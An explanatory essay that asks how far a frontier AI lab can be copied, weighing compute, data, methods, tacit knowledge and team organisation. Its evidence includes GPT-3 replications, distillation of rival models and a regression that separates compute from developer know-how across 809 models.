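# Can a Frontier AI Lab Be Copied? Evidence on Compute, Teams and Know-How

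## What would it mean to copy an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is an organisation whose best general-purpose AI model is at or near the highest capability of its time. Current examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a lab uses computing power, data, methods and specialised staff to produce large language models. These programs learn to predict text, and the lab then trains them further to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Researchers call the spread of models, methods and skills from one developer to others diffusion. How far it can go depends on which parts of a lab others can buy or reproduce.

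Suppose a rich company buys the same chips as a leading lab and hires fifty of the lab's researchers. It has the machines, fifty people who remember how the lab trained its last model, and every published method. It lacks the code, training data, internal tests and log of past experiments, which belong to the lab. It also lacks the colleagues those researchers used to ask when something broke. The company can probably rebuild some of this within weeks, but other parts might take years or turn out not to matter. Following one model from raw text to release helps to sort out which parts are which.

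### How a lab makes a model

Frontier labs publish little about their work, so the clearest evidence comes from developers slightly behind them. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models and releases their data, code and training logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the team's own comparison with four other open models, it ranks first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step computer work but does less well on expert-level science.

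The work starts with data. The team gathered web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and also built pipelines that generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Generating and filtering text takes compute, and deciding what to keep takes people. The contributor list includes eleven core contributors for the pretraining data alone. Intuition is a poor guide to which data will improve a model. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), in which the open-source AI company Hugging Face describes training a small model, gives the example of academic preprints, which look like ideal training material but can make small models worse.

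Developers therefore run small experiments before the expensive run. The computing power used for these trials is called experiment compute. One of the K2 Team's trials concerned batch size, the amount of text a model processes between two adjustments of its parameters. The team started from a figure that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had published for a model with a similar amount of training text. It then tested two scaled-down batch sizes on small models of three widths, with nine learning rates for each pairing, or 54 combinations in all. Halving the batch size cut the final training error by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text the models had not seen, the improvement was about 1% or less, and at one width the error rose slightly. The team judged this mixed result good enough and halved the batch size.

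Pretraining is the long training run in which a model learns to predict the next token. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and uses about 23.6 billion of its parameters at a time. Training compute is commonly approximated as six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter in use, which gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for this stage. Pretraining requires chips, fast connections between them, software that spreads the calculation across them, and engineers to monitor the run.

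The engineers watch for sudden jumps in the error. When one happens, an automatic monitor restarts the run from the last saved copy, but 40 times the run had to go back further. Late in the first phase, the error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarts from just before that point kept failing at nearly the same step, until a restart from a copy about 3,500 steps earlier got the run past it. The run then failed again a little further on, and the monitor restarted it from the same saved copy more than 40 times. The team had deliberately allowed such loops, because repeated failure at one step signals that an engineer should step in and decide how far to rewind.

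The model then goes through a shorter stretch of training on more carefully chosen text and longer documents, followed by post-training, which improves it for particular uses. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a checker scores the outcome. It merged the five into one model, looked for remaining weaknesses, and trained the merged model on demonstrations that targeted them. All this took only 13.3 days of computing. But thirty core contributors appear under post-training data, compared with thirteen under pretraining methods and infrastructure.

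Evaluation is part of every stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers another fully open model with a similar sequence of stages, describes a suite of tests built to guide decisions while the base model was still in development. A lab with poor tests cannot tell which of its small experiments succeeded, so its other inputs lose value.

### What a newcomer can buy

| Input | What it consists of | How a newcomer gets it |
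|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, power and networks, for experiments as well as the final run | Buys or rents it |
| Data | Raw text, synthetic text, tasks with checkable answers | Downloads what is public, rebuilds or licenses the rest |
| Methods | Model designs, training recipes, software | Reads what is public, rediscovers what is secret |
| People | Individual skill and judgement | Hires or trains them |
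| Organisation | Routines, internal tools, division of work | Builds it by working together |

Compute is the easiest of these to price. SpaceX, itself an AI developer, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. But a chip serves one user at a time, and somebody has to choose what to run on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, projects about $9 billion for the same budget in 2025. The rest of the 2024 spending went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released, so a company with identical chips would still face most of the problem of copying a lab.

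A follower that learns from the leader what works should be able to skip experiments and put more of its money into final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in two smaller Chinese developers and found that the share going to final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share fits the pattern, but it drops to about 12% if one product family, Hailuo, is excluded. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

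Any number of labs can use a published method at once, which isn't true of a chip. Hugging Face points out that the makers of Kimi K2 started from the design of DeepSeek-V3, and that anyone who starts with a proven design benefits from years of other people's debugging. Released data files are just as easy to copy. When a lab keeps a recipe secret, the obstacle to copying it is access. The recipe is written down on a company server, and an employee who leaves may remember the gist of it.

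Tacit knowledge is harder to transfer, even with full access. The philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, someone who rides a bicycle well cannot write instructions that would let a reader do the same. Unlike explicit knowledge, which can be shared in a document, tacit knowledge usually passes between people who work side by side.

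It is less clear than the literature sometimes suggests how much of model-making is tacit in this strict sense. Hugging Face describes a software fault that quietly damaged training and a run that the team restarted after a trillion tokens, and remarks that published papers leave such things out. Tunstall goes further in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the paper. But knowledge that is missing from papers can sometimes be written down. Once Hugging Face had published an account of the fault, any reader could check for it. An engineer's sense of how far to rewind a failing run is a better candidate for tacit knowledge, though the K2 Team managed to turn part of that job into an automatic rule.

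Research taste is the ability to choose questions and experiments that are worth the time and compute. It matters because, as Hugging Face notes, a perfect test of an irrelevant choice wastes as much compute as a sloppy test of an important one.

Organisational know-how is what a group can do because of its routines, tools and division of work, beyond what any one member knows. A headcount shows little of this. For example, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the same four engineers, Timm Ruland, David Fitzek, Max Lübbering and Richard Rutmann, as contributors to cluster tuning, scaling the training software and emergency debugging. A rival that hired those four would have most of the project's training side, but if it hired four people from the data side instead, it might have nobody who could keep the cluster running.

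In larger labs the pieces are spread more widely and somebody has to join them. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu 3 model, argues that organisations can do plenty of good detailed research and still fail by "not being able to put it together". He thinks this happens because the people training the models learn what works, but large organisations block that information with territorial disputes and orders from above. He draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If he is right, the fifty hires in the example could fail in a new company even if they are as able as before.

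### Three kinds of copying, three aims

A lab can also try to duplicate its own teams, for instance by setting up a second group to work on the next model. Secrecy is no obstacle, because the new group has the code, the data and colleagues to consult. But it has to share the lab's chips, and its results have to fit into the same product. Lambert thinks that groups for data acquisition and for creating tests are very easy to enlarge, whereas the group that makes the final choices on design and data seems impossible to scale, since a single model can have only one architecture.

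The remaining possibility is to use many copies of an AI system as researchers. Copying a trained model means copying its files, so every copy has all of the model's skills, including any that nobody could write down. The copies would still need computing power for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading lab would use only 5–10% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% to run their experiments. These figures are guesses about a future lab.

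Copying can also serve different aims, and people often use evidence about one as if it applied to another. Catching up means reaching a capability that another lab has already shown. Moving the frontier means reaching one that no lab has shown. Going faster means doing either in less calendar time.

Catching up may take few people. Hugging Face estimates that two or three, with enough compute, could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Tülu 3 had more than twenty authors, but Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could apply its approach. His rule of thumb is that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. These figures are practitioners' estimates, and nobody has measured them. They suggest that fifty experienced hires would be more than enough to reproduce last year's model, but they are little evidence of whether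 the same team could produce next year's.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A lab with less compute than its rivals can invent better methods, replicate theirs, or use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Only invention offers a way to overtake the leader, while replication and distillation mainly help a lab catch up, which puts it in a better position to overtake later.

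Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would have to train a model with it, which the Epoch AI essay assumes would take three months. Getting started also takes time. Tülu 3 took from mid-July to 21 November 2024, and Lambert thinks a team already working on the same thing all year would have needed about a month less.

### Why the evidence is thin

A clean test would give two teams the same chips and data and vary only the staff. Hardly anyone could afford that at the price of a frontier model, so researchers have to learn from what companies already do. Companies reproduce one another's models, and some recruit rivals' staff in bulk, as Meta did for its Superintelligence Labs. Researchers can also compare AI with other fields where tacit knowledge has been studied.

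Secrecy limits all of this evidence. Lambert calls the structure of training teams at the leading labs "a closely guarded secret", and Denain and Wu could make their comparison only because MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Developers that release a model openly do not always disclose how they made it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases of openly available models on 24 points of pretraining disclosure. In 24 comparisons of successive releases within a model family, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. Every developer described the stages of training, but only two releases met the standard for reporting how much compute the final training used, although some others gave partial figures.

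There are also few cases, and in each, money, staff and time change together. A company that hires fifty well-known researchers will usually buy more chips in the same year, and published methods will have improved by the time its next model appears. If the model is good, the reason could be the researchers, the chips or the better methods.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models and separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer. The developer effect is the closest thing to an industry-wide measure of know-how, but it combines good datasets, fine-tuning strategies, stronger models used as teachers and engineering skill. The regression gives one number for all of these, even though a newcomer with access to a dataset could copy it overnight but might need years to match the engineering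 skill.

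## How quickly have rivals reproduced a leading lab's models?

Single cases can sometimes separate factors that an industry-wide regression combines. The best-documented case is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI published a paper on it in May 2020 but kept the model on its own servers. Other developers then knew what to build and roughly how, but they still had to work out whatever the paper left out and obtain things no paper can supply, such as chips.

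### GPT-3 and its followers

Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, trace how GPT-3 and eight similar models came about. He found that DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. But the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after publication.

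The better model came long before the equal one partly because of how Cottier defines replication: training a model from scratch with an architecture identical to the original's and getting within 2% of its performance on the same benchmarks. A lab that can beat GPT-3 has little reason to do this. DeepMind had also started scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Meta, however, wanted a model of GPT-3's class that outside researchers could study, as Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT*.

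The 23-month gap also overstates how long the work took. Cottier estimates that the OPT project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and that the paper came out about four months later. Most of the gap passed before Meta began the project, and the job got easier in that time. Nvidia's A100 chips replaced the V100s that OpenAI had used, and Nvidia released better versions of Megatron-LM, free software for splitting a large model across many chips.

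Publication dates can also exaggerate a rival's lag. Cottier thinks DeepMind held back the Gopher paper by about nine months, so the time between papers would have made DeepMind look much further behind than it was.

His estimates of what the two models took are as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
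| Compute cost including experiments and failed runs | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier's interval for the team sizes is generally 50% either way. The middle row has the weakest support, because he assumed that a project's total compute costs about three times as much as its final run, a ratio he based on intuition and one expert's opinion. The sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run is better supported, but it has little to do with know-how, because anyone could rent an A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as a V100 for this purpose.

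Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. Data and algorithmic insights were not significant bottlenecks, since data cost far less and most of the insights became public. For an average project, he estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as labour (90% interval 3 to 81). This comparison supports the ranking less than it appears to, because it counts salaries but, as he acknowledges, leaves out the cost of finding people who can do the job.

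He is also 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a collaboration with one. But such companies tend to have both money and experienced engineers, so the pattern doesn't show whether a lack of money or a lack of experienced engineers held everyone else back.

EleutherAI is a more useful case because it had the people before it had the chips. It is an independent research collective founded to replicate GPT-3. It got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained with roughly a third of GPT-3's compute, on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave lent for free. Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that compute had held the team back more than talent. This is only one case, but it is consistent with ranking compute above talent.

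### How far money can replace experience

Compute and expertise can partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimates that replicating GPT-3 on a total compute budget of about $2 million (90% interval $0.5 million to $5 million) would have taken people and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million), four people would have been enough if they had a combined two years of full-time experience with models of at least a billion parameters.

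These estimates come partly from a simple formula for the compute budget B:

B = K × Q × P × D ÷ U

Q is the number of operations in the final training run, about 3.14 × 10^23 for GPT-3. P is the list price of one operation on a rented chip running at full speed, and D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays. U is utilisation, the fraction of the chip's top speed that the training software achieves. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute for the final run, so a team that runs many experiments or has many failed attempts has a high K.

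At 2022 prices, Q × P is about $0.8 million. Cottier's example of a top lab would pay about $1 million, because it owns its chips (D = 0.3), gets half their top speed (U = 0.5) and spends as much on preliminary work as on the final run (K = 2). His less experienced team would pay about $8.6 million, because it rents chips on a one-year contract (D = 0.63), gets 30% of their top speed (U = 0.3) and uses five times the final run's compute in total (K = 5).

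The second team pays almost nine times as much. Extra experiments and failures raise its costs by a factor of 2.5, and slower software raises them by a factor of about 1.7. Both depend largely on skill. The remaining factor of 2.1 comes from renting compute instead of owning it, which depends on capital. On these numbers, experience saves a lab about three-quarters of its compute bill. The inputs are judgements, and Cottier was only 70% confident that the conclusions were right to within a factor of two. Still, a fourfold increase in cost is a modest barrier for a large company, which suggests that in 2022 a rich newcomer could have made up for most of its inexperience by spending more.

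That holds only for copying a model whose design was already public. The formula takes Q as given, but someone first had to find out that running 3 × 10^23 operations was worth paying for.

### What went wrong at Meta

Meta published the OPT team's 114-page logbook along with the model. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI explains that it released all its notes so that other researchers could build on the work more easily. The logbook is a rare account of what the GPT-3 paper had left for others to work out.

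The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describe the project using the logbook. The team had 1,024 chips for three months. It first did trial runs on a smaller model, which exposed serious problems in the dataset. Some early runs were worthless because of a bug in the code that splits the model's calculations between chips. The team then started a full-scale run (run 11 in the logbook), saw from the error curves that it was going badly, and replaced it with run 12, which used different settings. Settings that had worked on small models did not always work on the large one, and the team had no time to search for better ones, so it stayed as close as it could to other groups' published settings.

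After that the machines kept breaking. The logbook has entries such as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "We need to swap out 68." Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts over two months and more than 100 machines taken out of service, and estimate at least 70 more automatic restarts. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, isolated the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy. A separate write-up, *OPT-175B*, puts overall uptime between 51.7% and 58.9%. The team estimated that an idle cluster cost $2,500 an hour.

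Training was also unstable. Several times the model's error shot up and did not come back down. The engineers found that they could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Two internal measurements tended to go wrong around the time of a failure, so they chose a copy from a point where the first was still normal and after which the second was falling. Other fixes worked less well. When they switched to a simpler training algorithm, progress stalled, and they switched back.

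Hardware failure on this scale calls for patience and good routines, which a newcomer can develop during the run, though some chips will sit idle. Choosing the restart point is harder, but the OPT team, like the K2 Team, reduced part of that choice to a rule that takes two sentences in its paper. Despite the interruptions, the OPT team also reached 147 trillion operations per second on each chip, about 47% of an A100's top speed and close to the figure in Cottier's example of a top lab.

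EleutherAI gained some of its know-how by talking to other labs. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the group had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also already trained several smaller models, but she thought it had probably still been a bit lucky to succeed with so little testing.

### Was it really a replication?

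Members of EleutherAI say the group chose to stop before building a full-size copy of GPT-3. If so, GPT-NeoX is poor evidence that independent groups were unable to replicate GPT-3, although EleutherAI may also have been short of compute, as Black described.

The other objection is that OPT never matched GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 16 standard language tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, both families of models behaved too erratically to judge. With worked examples, they write in one place that OPT lagged behind and in another that the two performed similarly on average. They also ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's paid interface and could not reproduce its published score on one reading test. The two companies must have tested their models differently, which makes a 2% criterion very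 hard to apply.

Cottier later wrote, in reply to a reader, that if he were starting again he would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. If so, 23 months is a minimum, and no exact copy existed when he finished his study. But by the end of 2022 several other developers had built models he judged at least as good as GPT-3, and a company that wants to compete needs the capability more than an exact copy.

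### Copying a result without the recipe

OpenAI had published GPT-3's design, but later followers often had much less information. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, won the CASP14 competition by a wide margin. DeepMind did not publish the details until July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team released its own system, RoseTTAFold.

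The academics knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture. According to Epoch AI, they had no access to the specific design, the error measure DeepMind used in training, or its training innovations. On a score of how closely predicted protein shapes match the real ones, RoseTTAFold reached about 80% on the competition's proteins and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The outline was therefore enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy within seven months. The ten-point gap might be due to the details DeepMind withheld, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold also used only half as much training compute, and nobody has separated the two effects.

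Reasoning models, a more recent case, are language models that work through a problem in a long stretch of text before they answer. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it had trained it. Several other labs had reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had one within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real lags were longer than the public dates suggest.

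The best-known follower is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a base model it already had and trained it to imitate a small set of worked solutions. The main stage was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using GRPO, a method DeepSeek developed. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a checker scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. This improves the model's reasoning without anyone having to show it how to reason. DeepSeek then collected good outputs, trained on them, and ran reinforcement learning again.

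Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, against a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on its earlier GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek used a tenth as much compute, but only OpenAI knows the actual figure for o1. R1 is also a looser reproduction than OPT was meant to be, because DeepSeek matched o1's kind of ability, on at least some benchmarks, with a method it had largely worked out for itself.

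### Why it helps to know that something works

Even if the followers did not have the recipe, the leader's success may have shown them that the goal was achievable. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too, so they put a lot of effort into trying. The name refers to Roger Bannister's 1954 running record, which others soon matched.

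Besides encouraging a lab, news of a rival's success can reduce the number of experiments it needs to run. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ideas, only one of which works, and bugs make even that one fail on its first two tries. A lab that doesn't know which idea is good has to try each of them three times, for up to 30 experiments. If it gives up on each idea after one failure, it saves compute but discards the good one. If a rival then announces a success and lets slip enough to rule out all but two of the ideas, the lab needs at most six experiments. Before the announcement, a bad result might have meant that the idea was wrong. Afterwards, a mistake in the code is more likely, so the engineers keep looking for it.

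GPT-3 seems to have led the strongest labs to scale up their own language models sooner. Cottier concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but hadn't realized how useful it would be or how predictable the benefits of scale were. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 led both labs to scale up about six months earlier, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Google still took around 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with its PaLM model, and Cottier attributes the length of the delay to a lack of interest in scaling. Across all his cases, he ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important accelerating factor, ahead of donated compute and free training software.

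A lab can keep its code and papers secret, but it can't sell a product without showing what the product does, and that may be the most valuable information for a capable rival.

### Training on a rival's model

A product gives away something else too, namely its answers, which a rival can use for distillation. Researchers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student". The process works roughly like this:

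1. The developer collects questions that cover the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies, including the written-out reasoning where the teacher shows it.
3. It filters the replies. Where an answer can be checked, it throws out the wrong ones.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved text one token at a time, just as in pretraining.

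In distillation, as the term was originally used, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A teacher might give "car" a probability of 60% and "vehicle" 30%, which provides more information than the word "car" alone. Customers of a closed model usually see little beyond the text, so a rival has to train on that.

Distillation can require little text. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models using 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. That is less than 0.03% of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain the largest K2 model. Distillation also takes little compute because the student model trains directly on good solutions the teacher has already found, whereas a model in reinforcement learning may produce many failed attempts for each good solution.

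DeepSeek's student models were versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The results show how much of the teacher model's performance the students keep as they get smaller. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
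| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student model with 7 billion parameters stays within five points of its teacher on MATH, but trails it by 24 points on AIME, where the problems are harder, and by 22 on GPQA. MATH scores alone therefore overstate how well distillation copies a model. Epoch AI finds that the reduction in compute also depends on the benchmark. Compared with ordinary training, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, but orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score.

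The evidence across a wider range of tasks is patchy. The fully open Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it can account for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini does nearly as well as GPT-5 in head-to-head votes, where people preferred the larger model about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's small models fall well behind on some other benchmarks. Epoch AI tentatively guesses from cases like these that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

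### The accusations against Chinese labs

In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange was about 10,000 tokens long, as Nathan Lambert of Interconnects suggests, the total would be about 100 billion tokens, or 25 times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used to distill R1. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and Epoch AI agrees.

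The accusation comes from a competitor, and independent evidence on who has trained on whose outputs is weak. One method, which its users call "slop forensics", finds the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often and builds a family tree from the overlaps. Such a tree could be read as showing that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but models can also pick up one another's habits from AI-written text on the open web. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give the method. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's own models might have learned from DeepSeek's.

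Even if the accusations are entirely true, copying would not explain everything these labs can do. Lambert argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A lab therefore still has to build the practice environments and run the training. Final training runs also made up a small share of MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending, which suggests that copying has not replaced research.

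Distillation has other limits. A student tends to do worse at recalling facts, and its developer may have tuned it to particular benchmarks, so that it scores better than it performs in general use. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. The leader can also withhold its best model, or sell it only to selected customers. Distillation also copies only the teacher's behaviour, so the student's developer does not learn how the leader chose its data or which experiments failed, which it will need to know once there is no stronger model to learn from.

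### How far behind are open models?

All these channels affect how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, which outsiders can track over time. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, and many of the strongest come from Chinese companies. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared them with the frontier on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. By this measure, the lag had stayed roughly constant, even though the gap in training compute had grown somewhat over the same period.

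The lag is a poor measure of how long it takes to copy a lab. An index built from benchmarks overstates the ability of models that their developers have tuned to benchmarks. The leaders also hold finished models back for a while, as OpenAI seems to have done with o1, so the true lag is longer than the lag between public releases.

The open-weight lag can also overstate how far behind a company is. Alibaba, for example, releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed. Meta has gone back and forth on whether to release its strongest models. Each such decision changes the lag without any change in what the company knows. Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

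## How much of a model's performance comes from compute rather than know-how?

Followers often had newer chips, a public design or a rival's outputs to learn from, so no single case shows how much compute mattered and how much know-how did. Mertens and colleagues try to separate the two with a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

### How the regression works

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. The study converts each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 20% has log-odds of about −1.39. This conversion allows for the fact that a model at 95% has little room left to improve. The equation is then a sum:

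log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + model

In the compute term, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period term takes one of three values, depending on when the model came out, and captures progress that all developers share. The developer term, or "secret sauce", measures how much better a company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute and release period. Ten companies have their own developer term, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The model term covers whatever is left over.

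Dividing any of the last three terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts the term into a multiple of compute. For example, the period term for the latest models is 0.69, which gives 7.5, so a model from the last period performs as well as one from the first period trained with 7.5 times as much compute. Researchers call training compute adjusted this way "effective compute."

The table applies these multiples to a model that scores 20%.

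| Change | Multiple of compute | Added to log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's advantage over small developers | 2.3 | 0.28 | 25% |
| Shared progress over the whole period | 7.5 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Ten times the compute | 10 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Microsoft's advantage over small developers | 60.5 | 1.41 | 50% |
| Growth in compute between the best early and best late model | 5,000 | 2.92 | 82% |

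Microsoft's estimated advantage is worth more than a tenfold increase in compute, but much less than the increase in frontier compute over the same period.

### Two answers to the same question

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explain 14–18%, and shared progress explains only a few per cent. Almost half (47%) remains unexplained.

The study's best-known figure, that scale accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from breaking down the scores of only two models, the best in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and the best in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). Scale accounts for 77% of the first score and 88% of the second. These shares depend partly on the amount of compute chosen as the baseline, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published figures fit a baseline of around 10^18 FLOP. A baseline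 of 10^21 would give roughly 62% and 84%.

The change in score between the two models avoids this problem. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds. Compute raised it by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7 and the difference between the two developers by 0.3, while the model term lowered it by 1.3. On these figures, the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose.

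Know-how matters more for cheap, moderately capable models than for frontier models, which still take enormous amounts of compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with company advantages and shared progress contributing about equally.

### The same lab does not repeat its best result

The model term varies surprisingly widely among the ten major developers' models. A model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after the regression accounts for developer and release period. If an average model scored 50%, these two would score about 65% and 35% with the same amount of compute.

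That 41-fold gap is larger than the roughly 26-fold gap between the least and most efficient of the ten companies. So even with largely the same staff, machines and internal tools, a lab doesn't reliably repeat its best result. A newcomer that copied the whole lab should expect to produce a model typical of that lab, which might be much worse than the lab's best. For the same reason, one excellent model is weak evidence that its developer has know-how that others lack.

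Some of the gap has more ordinary explanations. A lab may design a model for programming rather than academic questions. Two models in the same period can be nine months apart, and errors in the compute figures also end up in the model term. But GPT-4.5, whose model term is negative, shows that a very large model can disappoint a strong lab. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

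### How good are the compute figures?

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. For closed models like this one, Mertens and colleagues rely on estimates by Alan D. Thompson, who starts from a guess at the number of parameters and a typical ratio of training text to parameters, then adjusts for what the lab has said. The resulting estimate for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27.

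This figure is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs has a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 operations, about 60 times less. Another Epoch AI analysis puts the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the run at 90 to 165 days. Even the largest cluster and longest run, with every chip at its top speed of about 10^15 operations per second, would total only 1.4 × 10^27. At realistic speeds, the midpoints of those ranges give around 3 × 10^26.

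With the rest of the regression unchanged, an estimate of 3 × 10^26 would cut compute's contribution to the frontier improvement from 2.9 to about 2.0, out of a total of 2.5. Epoch AI's lower estimate would cut it to 1.5. Compute would still be the largest factor, but it would no longer account for all of the improvement.

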